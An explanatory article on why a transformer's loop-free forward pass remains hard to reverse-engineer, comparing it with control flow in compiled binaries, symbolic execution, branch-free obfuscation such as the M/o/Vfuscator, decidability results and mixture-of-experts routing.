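# Why a transformer's forward pass is hard to analyze although it has no loops or branches

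## Straight-line code and the transformer forward pass

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more likely that token is to come next. One run from text to scores is called a forward pass. The network's behavior depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the algorithms in those numbers.

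Researchers who analyze transformers often compare their work with reverse engineering, the recovery of a program's logic from compiled machine code. Much of the difficulty of following machine code comes from its control flow, meaning the order in which instructions run and whatever determines that order. A transformer's forward pass has almost no control flow, because it runs the same operations in the same order on every text of a given length. Programmers call this straight-line code. Compiler writers treat it as the easy case, but large transformers are still very hard to reverse-engineer.

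### Branches, loops and basic blocks

The ten lines below add up the absolute values of the numbers in a list `a`, stopping at the first zero.

```
1       total = 0
2       i = 0
3   L1: x = a[i]
4       if x == 0 goto L3
5       if x > 0 goto L2
6       x = -x
7   L2: total = total + x
8       i = i + 1
9       goto L1
10  L3: return total
```

The `goto` command moves execution to the line with the given label. Lines 4 and 5 are branches, points where a value computed at run time determines which instruction runs next. Line 9 always sends execution back to line 3, so lines 3 to 9 form a loop. How many times the loop runs depends on where the first zero is in the list.

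Compilers group lines of code into basic blocks. *Control Flow Analysis* (Allen, 1970) defines a basic block as a linear sequence of instructions with one entry point, the first instruction, and one exit point, the last. Once execution enters a block, everything in it runs. In Allen's control-flow graph, each block is a node, each possible transfer between blocks is an arrow, and a path is any route along the arrows. Under the procedure in *Basic Blocks*, a set of compiler lecture slides from Purdue University, a new block starts at the first line, at every line a jump can reach, and at every line right after a conditional jump. Here that gives six blocks (lines 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6, 7–9 and 10) and seven arrows, one of which leads from line 9 back to line 3.

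### What control flow costs an analyst

An analyst usually wants to know something about all inputs at once, such as whether any of them can crash a program. Symbolic execution is a technique from the 1970s for answering such questions by running the program on symbols instead of numbers. As *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) explains, the engine tracks the next instruction, a formula for each variable, and the conditions the input must have met to reach that instruction. An assignment changes a formula. A branch splits the analysis in two, with the branch condition added on one side and its negation on the other. A solver then searches for inputs that satisfy the accumulated conditions.

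One worked example is a short function of two 32-bit numbers, a and b, that fails when a is 2 and b is 0. Random tests would almost never hit that pair. A symbolic execution engine finds it by collecting the conditions 2(a + b) − 4 = 0, a ≠ 0 and b = 0 along one path and solving them.

The analysis takes so much computation because it splits at line 5 of the ten-line program for every nonzero number in the list, since each may be positive or negative. Thirty such numbers give 2^30 paths, or 1,073,741,824. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the general rule that n two-way branches can produce up to 2^n paths, a problem known as path explosion. The total can be lower than 2^n because some combinations of conditions contradict each other and the engine can discard them, but the signs of thirty separate numbers never contradict each other.

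Loops are worse. Nothing in the code limits how far away the first zero is, so the number of paths is unbounded. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains that the symbolic execution engine KLEE counts each further iteration as a new path because its history is longer. Engines therefore usually stop after a fixed number of iterations, and Bailey and Nicholas warn that this can miss bugs that appear only later. A more sophisticated engine can summarize what a loop does or find an invariant, a property that holds on every iteration, but Baldoni and colleagues listed precise summaries of nested loops as an open problem.

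All of this assumes that the analyst knows where each jump leads. In machine code, the destination can be a number computed at run time. Compilers produce such jumps for callbacks and multi-way `switch` statements, among other things. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Bit Left Behind* that this makes it impossible in general to recover a control-flow graph without running the program. Their tool avoids guesswork by treating every byte as a possible start of an instruction and letting every computed jump lead to any valid block. The output is correct but far larger than the original program and several times slower, and they present this overhead as a deliberate negative result. Tools that rely on guesses sometimes make mistakes. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) documents a build of the compression program xz in which the disassembler Ghidra missed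 several blocks of real code behind a single computed jump.

### What a single block makes easy

A basic block has only one execution path, so an analyst can trace each value back to exactly the instructions that produced it.

Compilers exploit this by giving each assignment its own variable name. Suppose a block sets V to 4, computes V + 5, sets V to 6 and computes V + 7. Renaming the two versions V1 and V2 turns the sums into V1 + 5 and V2 + 7, which makes clear which value each one uses. Renaming is harder with branches, because if one side sets V to 4 and the other sets it to 6, the code after the two sides rejoin could use either value. In 1991, Cytron, Ferrante and colleagues showed in *Efficiently Computing Static Single Assignment Form and the Control Dependence Graph* how to efficiently place special assignments at such joins, each meaning "V1 or V2, depending on how execution got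 here". Lecturers at the University of Michigan (2025) describe the same conversion as trivial for straight-line code.

An engine can recover some of the simplicity by merging paths. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a function that doubles y when x is below 5 and triples it otherwise. The engine can merge the two paths by recording the result as a single formula, "2y if x < 5, else 3y". The solver then has to handle a formula that contains a choice, which can slow it down badly.

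Straight-line code is also "easy" only in the sense that every value can be traced, and some questions about a traceable computation remain hard. Bailey and Nicholas count non-linear arithmetic and floating-point numbers among the things that solvers handle poorly. Both can occur in code without jumps, and they make up nearly all of a neural network.

### A forward pass from start to finish

*Transformers for software engineers*, a post on Nelson Elhage's blog Made of Bugs, presents a nearly complete transformer as an ordinary program. Elhage, a software engineer who had joined the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, used the dimensions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

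The pass begins with the embedding, a table that holds one vector of 12,288 numbers for each of roughly 50,000 tokens. The program looks up each token of the text and copies out its vector. Each position in the text then has its own vector, and together these vectors form the residual stream. Elhage treats each vector as an opaque data structure that allows two operations. A component can query the vector, by taking its dot product with another vector to get a single number, or update it, by adding another vector to it. No layer erases or replaces what the vector already holds.

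Next come 96 layers of identical structure and different parameters. Each starts with attention, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the only operation in the network that mixes information between positions. An attention layer in GPT-3 has 96 heads working side by side. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields three short vectors of 128 numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. For position t the head then does the following:

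1. It computes a score q_t · k_i for position t itself and for every earlier position i.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. This step is the softmax.
3. It adds up the value vectors v_i, each multiplied by its weight.
4. It multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, which brings it back to 12,288 numbers.

The layer sums the results of all its heads and adds the total to the residual stream. The calculation at each position excludes later positions, so the scores there depend only on the text up to that point.

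The second half of each layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. In GPT-3 it consists of 49,152 neurons. Each neuron has a vector for reading and a vector for writing. It takes the dot product of its reading vector with the state, puts the resulting number through a fixed function f, and multiplies its writing vector by what comes out. Summed over the neurons, the whole step is

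state ← state + Σ f(read · state) × write.

The function f is often ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU, a common alternative, is a smooth curve of similar shape. With either function, the same instructions follow whether z is positive or negative, so neither is a branch in the sense of lines 4 and 5 above. Elhage remarks that each neuron is almost trivially simple, and that the complexity of the MLP comes entirely from adding so many of them together.

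After the last layer, the unembedding takes the dot product of the final state with one learned vector per vocabulary token. These dot products are the output scores, or logits. The logits at the last position are the scores for each possible next token.

Elhage's program omits each token's position in the text, constant terms called biases, and layer normalization, which rescales the vectors to keep training stable. None of these would add a branch. The GPT pseudocode in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) includes all three and applies the same normalization formula at every position.

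### Loops with a known length

Written out like this, a forward pass is full of loops. What matters is when their length becomes known.

| Loop over | Rounds in GPT-3 | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| layers | 96 | the architecture |
| heads in an attention layer | 96 | the architecture |
| neurons in an MLP layer | 49,152 | the architecture |
| positions | up to 2,048 | the length of the text |

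In the section "Where are the Loops?" of *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) discusses recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. He observes that the number of loop iterations equals the size of the input, so an analyst can determine it without running the network. The same reasoning applies to the transformer, because no loop in its forward pass runs until a computed value reaches some threshold. By contrast, the loop in the ten-line program above ends at the first zero, so an analyst has to go through the numbers to find out how many times it runs.

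An analyst can therefore unroll the pass by writing out every round of every loop in sequence, which gives one long straight-line program for each text length. GPT-3 amounts to 2,048 such programs with the same parameters, and only the text's length determines which one runs.

The length of the text does change the amount of work. By Elhage's count, one attention head performs 2 · 128 · n · (2 · 12,288 + n) multiplications on a text of n tokens, or about 6.7 billion at 1,024 tokens and 14 billion at 2,048. People call transformers quadratic because part of this total grows with the square of n. That part makes up only 8% of the total at 2,048 tokens and would exceed the rest beyond 24,576 tokens.

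Albarghouthi also distinguishes control-flow graphs, which fix the order of operations, from data-flow graphs, which record only which operations depend on the results of others. He models neural networks as data-flow graphs without cycles. The operations can run in any order that computes each one's inputs first, and the answer is the same.

*Torch.fx* (Reed, DeVito and colleagues, 2021) describes a library that relies on this regularity to capture networks written in Python. It runs a network's code once on placeholder values and records each operation. A single recording is enough only if no computed value changes which operations run next. Reed and colleagues found this good enough for most networks, which they call "basic block programs", and their format for the recordings needs just six kinds of instruction. Transformers qualify, they write, "barring the loop needed for sequence generation",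 which runs one forward pass for each new token. In the standard design, the forward pass itself is one very large basic block. The exception is the type of transformer that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

### The comparison with compiled binaries

In June 2022 Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, set out the analogy with reverse engineering at length in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He describes the essay as an informal note on intuitions, and it reports no experiments. He matches up the two fields as follows.

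| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| reverse engineering | mechanistic interpretability |
| the program's binary | the parameters |
| the processor, virtual machine or interpreter | the architecture |
| memory, or the program's state | the activations in a layer |
| a variable, or a location in memory | a neuron, or a direction among the activations |

(Activations are the numbers a network computes during a pass, as opposed to the parameters, which stay the same from one pass to the next.)

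Olah uses the analogy to answer a worry about scale. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody could understand the network by going through every input. The same is true of ordinary software, but people can understand it because the code describes the behavior without listing every case. A network's parameters are also a finite description. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, but engineers eventually make sense of compiled operating systems, which are also very large.

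The table has no row for branches, jumps or loops. Olah treats the last row as central. A reader can't understand a statement like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer starts without variable names, often without knowing where in memory one variable ends and the next begins. The task is somewhat easier in ordinary programs, because most bytes hold one thing. In a network, the engineer has to divide a vector of thousands of numbers into parts that make sense separately, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, for reasons that don't depend on control flow.

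## The argument that the difficulty moves elsewhere

A natural explanation for why transformers are hard to analyze without branches or open-ended loops is that the difficulty has moved to another part of the program. The argument has four premises:

1. Branches and loops are a main source of difficulty in compiled binaries.
2. A forward pass has neither, once an analyst has unrolled its fixed-length loops.
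3. The function it computes is still as complicated as its task requires.
4. Complexity that is absent from the control flow must sit in the data flow, meaning in which computed values feed into which later ones.

The conclusion is that a forward pass stays hard to analyze. Premise 2 holds for the standard design. Premise 3 is hard to dispute, since a network that can continue both a legal contract and a chess game has to distinguish a great many situations, regardless of the order in which its instructions run. Premises 1 and 4 are weaker. "Analyze" also covers three different tasks, and the absence of loops helps much more with some than with others.

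### Three meanings of "analyze"

The easiest task is tracing one run, which means accounting for every number computed from a particular text on the way to the output. Because there are no loops, an analyst has nearly everything this task requires. The pass always finishes, whereas no general test can determine whether an arbitrary program will. The amount of computation is known in advance, and *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) points out that it grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the length of the text. The data-flow graph is exact, because there are no computed jumps whose destinations an analyst would have to guess. However, the trace is very long. GPT-3 does roughly one multiplication per parameter per token, or about 350 trillion for a text of 2,048 tokens, and a complete record of them may be of little help in analyzing the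 next text.

Proving that something holds for every input is harder. An analyst might want to prove, for example, that no text makes a network output a certain password. Rice's theorem, from 1951, states that no general procedure can correctly decide a question about what ordinary programs do, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The proof relies on programs that may run forever. A program that runs an unrelated computation and then squares a number is a squaring program only if the unrelated computation finishes. A perfect detector of squaring programs would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

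The theorem does not apply to a forward pass on text of limited length, because the pass always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs. One could in principle analyze the network by running it on all of them. This is impractical for GPT-3, where the number of possible inputs has more than 9,600 digits.

Sälzer and colleagues studied transformer encoders, in which every position can read every other, and asked whether any text leads to a chosen output. With no limit on the length of the text and no fixed limit on the precision of the numbers, the question is undecidable. Each single run finishes, but there are infinitely many possible lengths, and each gives a different straight-line program. The question becomes decidable if the length is capped, or if the arithmetic is fixed-width, meaning that every number has a set number of bits, as on real hardware. *The Computational Complexity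 of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) lists the same two restrictions for state space models, a rival architecture. Both restricted versions are still hard for transformer encoders. The version with capped length is NP-complete, and with fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary position embeddings, the worst-case time provably grows faster than any polynomial.

Interpretability researchers mostly want a short explanation that a person can use to predict or correct what the network does. Knowing that a forward pass will finish, and how much computation it will take, contributes almost nothing to such an explanation. Searching for one can also take too much computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many versions of the search for circuits, subsets of a network's components that suffice for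 a given behavior, are intractable even for approximate answers.

Proofs and explanations are related, though. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could prove a model's accuracy by trying every one, which took about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

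They also worked out how the models do it. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number just below it, and then copies what it attends to. Proofs that use this explanation are much shorter:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| treat the attention, copying and direct paths separately | 2^25 | 95.31% |
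| also use the explanation of how each path works | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, even if they hardly ever do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The results also show that decidability helps little in practice, because Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers as the longest for which trying every input was feasible.

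### Complexity is not conserved

There is no conservation law for complexity in programs, although premise 4 sounds as if a program had a fixed amount that could only move from one place to another.

A network can lack loops and branches without having a complex data flow in their place. One example is a network whose layers only multiply by a matrix, with no ReLU or softmax. Three layers compute W₃(W₂(W₁x)), which equals (W₃W₂W₁)x, so an analyst can multiply the matrices together once and study the result instead of the layers. At GPT-3's width, 96 such layers would have 14.5 billion parameters, and a single matrix with 151 million could replace them. Each entry in that matrix is the weight of one input number in one output number. Proofs are easy too. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible value of an output is the sum of the absolute values in its row. Olah mentions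 that linearity allows a similar shortcut in attention-only transformers, whose operations researchers can describe in terms of the model's inputs and outputs without interpreting the steps between them.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that premise 3 rules out a purely linear network, because such a network computes only simple functions. But then the network is hard to analyze because of its nonlinear steps, not because it lacks loops.

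Straight-line code can also be hard by design. AES, a widely used block cipher, scrambles a 128-bit block of data with a secret key. The version with 128-bit keys puts the block through ten rounds of table lookups, byte shuffles and bitwise additions, which a programmer can write out in sequence without a branch. Anyone who has the key can trace a run, and the public specification is short enough to teach in introductory courses. But recovering the key from inputs and outputs is so hard that the best attacks published in the cipher's first two decades were only a few times faster than trying every key. All of this is equally true if the programmer writes the rounds as a loop, because the difficulty comes from the data flow.

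Even when logic does move from one form to the other, the amount of it can change enormously. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol, so it is close to pure control flow. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that for certain transformers of size n, the size of the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2^n). They used simplified transformers in which each attention head picks out a single position, and showed that these can count up to doubly exponential numbers.

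Packing logic into data flow can make a program far smaller but also much harder to analyze for its size. To check whether an automaton accepts any input at all, an analyst only has to search for a path through its states. For the transformers, the same question is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed to answer it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. These are worst cases that Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed, and their proof does not imply that training finds networks like them.

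A more direct test is to keep the architecture fixed and change only the weights. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. The network isn't a transformer, but it also has no loops. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. They gave the network to two AI models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. The models could inspect the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also found the same method in the weights. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and another four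 compute where it will come down. The second layer moves the paddle to that spot.

A network with the same architecture, trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error), uses nearly all of its weights. Trained networks are also much harder to read. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra identified from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Opus 5.5 did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but showed no sign of tracing the computation in between. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ahmed gave the model no tools and the tasks were different. Still, none of these networks has loops, so the lack of loops can't explain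 why one reads like a program and another doesn't.

Tidy weights may not be available for every task. There is no obvious program for recognizing handwritten digits, for example, and Astra's hand-written networks averaged 50% accuracy on that task, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

A weaker version of premise 4 holds. If a task requires treating many cases differently and the code has no branches, the computed values have to represent the distinctions between cases. How hard those distinctions are to read depends on how the network encodes them.

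### How much of the difficulty in binaries comes from control flow

Decompilers, which reverse engineers use to turn machine code back into readable source code, give premise 1 some support. The paper *Decaf* (2026) names three stages that remain central to them: recovering the control-flow graph, restructuring it into statements like `if` and `while`, and type analysis.

But control flow has one advantage for the analyst, because the binary must contain the jumps for the processor to run it. It doesn't have to contain the names of variables or most of their types. According to *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), compilation "irrevocably destroys some information". A tool can only guess the lost names from how programmers usually write.

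Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of difficulty directly in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. They asked 50 computer science undergraduates to trace one run, in the sense above, by predicting the output of short functions without running them. Some students saw the original code, and others saw versions with meaningless variable names or scrambled control flow.

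| Version | Correct, both languages | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 40.5% | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| meaningless names | 38.7% | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| scrambled control flow | 34.1% | 25.8% | 42.6% |

Overall, the results favor premise 1, since scrambling the control flow lowered scores by 6.3 percentage points and renaming by only 1.8. But in JavaScript renaming lowered scores more, and in Python students did better with either change than with the original. Each version received only 106 to 131 answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't settle which kind of difficulty is greater.

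*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2022) contains interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona said that reverse engineers need to understand loops and registers, but that experts spend most of their time guessing what the program is for. The notes describe one "big disanalogy" with neural networks. In software, the representations that matter are mostly those of the inputs, which are easy and standard. For instance, an image has a height and a width, and a block of floating-point multiplication in code that handles images is probably decompression. In a network, finding the representations is very hard and a large part of the work.

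Yona also treats control flow as an aid to analysis. Suppose an engineer wants to find the code in Photoshop that checks serial numbers. A wrong number produces a pop-up, so the engineer sets a breakpoint, an instruction to pause, everywhere the program can create a pop-up. The breakpoint that triggers leads back to the check. This works because most of the program doesn't run on any given occasion, whereas in a forward pass every breakpoint would trigger every time.

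A reply to the notes gives a reason to discount this testimony. Florian Magin, who works on automated reverse engineering, wrote that the modern practice is feasible only because tools developed over decades do whatever a machine can do. Recovering control flow is a large part of what those tools do. An expert may find it easy because software has already done most of it, in which case premise 1 would describe the problem itself more accurately than an expert's daily work.

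Yona's goal is also more modest than the argument assumes. He almost never tries to decompile a whole program, because he considers it a waste of time, and instead looks for the one part that matters. This surprised Nanda in 2022. By July 2025, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda was running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had moved away from hoping to fully reverse-engineer models.

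Olah's essay addresses the same point for neural networks. Olah thinks a network can be understood only if its variables are understandable, and that modularity, the division of a program into separate parts, makes the job easier but isn't the key many people expect it to be. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to read, but he calls the prospect of reading one whose memory didn't divide into variables with coherent meanings "terrifying".

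If Yona and Olah are right, it is misleading to say that the difficulty moves, because understanding a program has always depended on variables that someone can make sense of. Programmers habitually supply such variables because they have to read their own code. Training doesn't require the variables to be readable, and superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, makes them harder to separate. A trained network with ordinary branches and loops would have the same problem, and its control flow would also need to be analyzed.

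## Replacing branches with data: selectors, gates and expert routing

Programmers can remove every branch from a program while keeping its decisions, and some do this to make the program hard to reverse-engineer. The best-known tool for this is the M/o/Vfuscator, a compiler whose output consists almost entirely of one x86 instruction, `mov`, which copies a value from one place to another. Domas (2015) based it on Stephen Dolan's 2013 proof that `mov` can carry out any computation, given a single jump back to the start. The compiler's output is a useful comparison for transformers because an analyst can study the same program with and without its branches.

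### An `if` without a branch

Domas works through the statement IF X == Y THEN X = 100. An ordinary compiler would produce a branch that skips the assignment when X and Y differ. The branch-free version always writes 100 somewhere, and data decides where:

```
place[0] = address of a dummy variable
place[1] = address of X
write 100 to place[X == Y]
```

The comparison `X == Y` gives 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they aren't. The same instructions run in both cases, but they write to different variables. If both values are 3, the write goes to X. If X is 2 and Y is 3, it goes to the dummy variable, which has no effect on anything else.

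The comparison doesn't need a branch either. It uses a row of spare memory cells and treats X and Y as positions in that row:

| Step | X = 3, Y = 3 | X = 2, Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| write 0 to cell number X | cell 3 holds 0 | cell 2 holds 0 |
| write 1 to cell number Y | cell 3 holds 1 | cell 3 holds 1 |
| read cell number X | 1 | 0 |

The program does arithmetic by table lookup. To add 1 to a number, it reads the entry at the position given by that number in a table that lists 1, 2, 3 and so on.

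Compilers routinely do something milder, called if-conversion. The ten-line program at the start flips the sign of x at line 6, unless the branch at line 5 skips it. A compiler can instead compute both x and −x and keep one with a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. Processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong, so computing both sides is often faster if both are short. Compilers avoid if-conversion when a side is long, or when running a side that the branch would have skipped could cause an error, such as a division by zero.

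### Linearizing a whole program

In *Combating Control Flow Linearization*, Kirsch, Jonischkeit and colleagues (2017) describe how to extend the trick from one statement to a complete program. Their name for it is control-flow linearization, and the recipe has five steps:

1. Give every variable two locations in memory, a real one and a scratch one.
2. Give every basic block a label, and store the label of the block whose turn it is in a state variable.
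3. At the start of each block, compare its label with the state variable. If they match, set a flag called `on`. While the flag is set, writes go to the real locations, and otherwise they go to scratch.
4. At the end of the active block, store the label of its successor in the state variable and clear the flag.
5. After the last block, jump back to the first.

The result is one basic block that jumps to itself. All six blocks of the ten-line program would run on every sweep. A list of thirty nonzero numbers followed by a zero would take 31 sweeps, because each sweep handles one number. The number of sweeps therefore still depends on the data, whereas nothing in a forward pass repeats a data-dependent number of times. Domas disguised even the last jump by ending each sweep with an illegal `mov` and registering the start of the program as the handler for the resulting error.

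Linearized code runs every block, so an inactive block may read from an invalid address and crash the program, even though its results don't matter. The code therefore has to substitute a safe address whenever a block is inactive.

Kirsch and colleagues measured the cost on a program that finds prime numbers and on SHA-256, a standard algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of data:

| Version | Primes | SHA-256 |
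|---|---|---|
| original | 0.88 s | 0.02 s |
| linearized, ordinary arithmetic | 5.03 s | 0.4 s |
| ordinary jumps, `mov`-only arithmetic | 62.82 s | 8.09 s |
| linearized, `mov`-only arithmetic | 289.47 s | 60.57 s |

Linearization alone made the two programs about 6 and 20 times slower. Replacing the arithmetic with table lookups slowed them far more and increased the SHA-256 code from 5,672 bytes to 213,740.

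### Hiding the control flow and getting it back

Linearized code has no branches where a symbolic execution engine could split cases. The engine follows a single path on which the destination of nearly every write depends on the input, and its formulas have to cover all the cases at once.

Kirsch and colleagues tested this on Fauxware, a small login program with a backdoor that accepts one hard-coded set of credentials. They ran the symbolic execution engine angr on three versions:

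| Version | Time | Paths explored | Found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5.1 s | 2 | yes |
| after the M/o/Vfuscator | 1,704.3 s | 1 | no |
| after recovery | 17.9 s | 3 | yes |

On the obfuscated version, angr stopped at its block limit without producing a result. Without the limit, it ran for six hours and still produced nothing. The recovered version still had the `mov`-only arithmetic, so angr seems to have failed because the branches were missing. A program with only one path can evidently be harder to analyze than the same program with several.

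The recovery tool, DeMovfuscator, works in four stages:

1. It finds the `on` flag by tracing how the program uses a two-entry array that holds the address of the flag and the address of its scratch copy. It also identifies the lookup tables, by reading each one at two chosen inputs for which every arithmetic operation gives a different result.
2. It finds the labels. From each instruction that sets the flag, it works backward to the condition for setting it, which is that the state variable equals the block's label. An automatic solver then computes which value makes the condition true.
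3. It finds the jumps. Instructions that clear the flag mark the ends of blocks. If the condition for clearing it is constant, the original jump was unconditional, and if it depends on other values, the jump was conditional.
4. It assembles the control-flow graph and patches ordinary jumps back into the program.

This took between 0.2 and 3.7 seconds on four test programs, including SHA-256 and AES. The graph for the prime-number program closely matched its source code. The tool also recovered the control flow of every obfuscated program that Kirsch and colleagues collected from the internet and from hacking competitions. It can't determine where a computed jump leads, but it finds the blocks that such jumps can reach. It doesn't change the arithmetic, so the recovered SHA-256 program still takes 8.09 seconds instead of 0.02.

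### Hard and graded selection

Linearized code runs the code from every branch, then keeps some results and discards the rest. A standard transformer also runs all its components, but it mostly scales their results up or down instead of keeping or discarding them entirely. Mixture-of-experts models, the exception to the single basic block, select certain experts and run only those.

| Mechanism | What runs | How selection works |
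|---|---|---|
| linearized code | every block | a flag that is 0 or 1 |
| ReLU | every neuron | passes a positive number unchanged, blocks a negative one |
| GELU | every neuron | multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 |
| attention | every readable position | weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 |
| mixture of experts | a few experts | picks the highest scores, then weights the picked experts |

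ReLU comes closest to the `on` flag because it multiplies a number by 1 or by 0. Each neuron can be on or off, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This factor is 0.84 at z = 1, 0.16 at z = −1 and 0.001 at z = −3, but it never reaches zero. Attention behaves similarly. If a head gives three positions the scores 5, 2 and 0, the softmax turns these into weights of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%.

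Many recent models use neurons with an explicit gate. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the common version as Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron computes two numbers, and one controls how much of the other gets through. This is a selector in Domas's sense, except that it can also let part of a number through.

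With the `on` flag, exactly one block is active. With weights of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, the head mixes all three positions, so saying that it "selected" the first leaves out 5.3% of the weight, which may matter. Remainders of this kind weakened the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues.

### Routing tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in most or all of its layers with a set of separate MLPs, the experts, and a small router. The design is now standard. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted that all ten of the top-ranked models with published architectures on one leaderboard used it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open models from OpenAI, describes a typical router. For each token, it does the following:

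1. It multiplies the token's current state by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the four highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It applies the softmax to those four scores to turn them into weights.
4. It runs the four experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has 32 experts per layer and uses four of them for each token, so each layer has 35,960 possible sets of experts. Across its 24 layers, a single token could take about 2 × 10^109 routes. This is an upper limit, since many combinations may never occur, but it is comparable to the path explosion in compiled programs.

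Routing fits the definition of a branch, because a value computed during the pass decides which experts run. But all routed experts in a layer have the same shape, so the processor performs the same multiplications whichever ones it uses, and only the address of the parameters changes. Domas's selector computes an address to write to, and a router in effect computes addresses to read from. An engineer could linearize the layer by running all 32 experts and multiplying 28 of the outputs by zero. The expert layers would then take eight times the computation, but the result would be the same, so routing doesn't give the model any ability that the linearized version lacks.

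The router's choice of expert is of some practical use to an analyst. A breakpoint on one expert would trigger only for the tokens that reach it, or one token in eight if the router spread them evenly. DeepSeek (2026) reports that in the first few layers of its V4 models, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's ID alone. Anyone with the function could list those choices for the whole vocabulary without running the model.

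However, different routes don't always mean different behavior. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, took correct solutions to hard math problems and, one token at a time, replaced the experts chosen in the last layer of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They tried 32 alternative sets per token and recorded the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For 79% of tokens the choice hardly mattered, with a probability of 99.6% under the model's own route and 99.8% under the best one tried. For the 7% of tokens where the model was least certain, the probabilities were 40.2% and 60.6%, and the model's own route was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pick.

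Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, which directly measures the result of only the route taken. The alternatives they tried all came from the 32 highest-scoring of 128 experts, so the finding doesn't mean that any expert would do. But it does mean that counting routes overstates the number of cases an analyst has to distinguish. A programmer usually writes a branch because the two sides should do different things, whereas a router may choose between experts that do much the same thing.

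### Are experts easier to interpret?

If each expert handled one recognizable kind of input, analysts could read the routing much like a `switch` statement. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how close real models come to this.

The most encouraging results concern the neurons inside experts. Using toy models, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, 2025) found that experts represent features more separately when the model uses a smaller share of its experts at a time. Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 full-size models by training simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of code, from the activations of a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough in an expert, but much less often in an ordinary MLP. The classifiers did better on OLMoE, a small open model that uses about 1 billion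 parameters per token, than on a related ordinary model that uses 7 billion.

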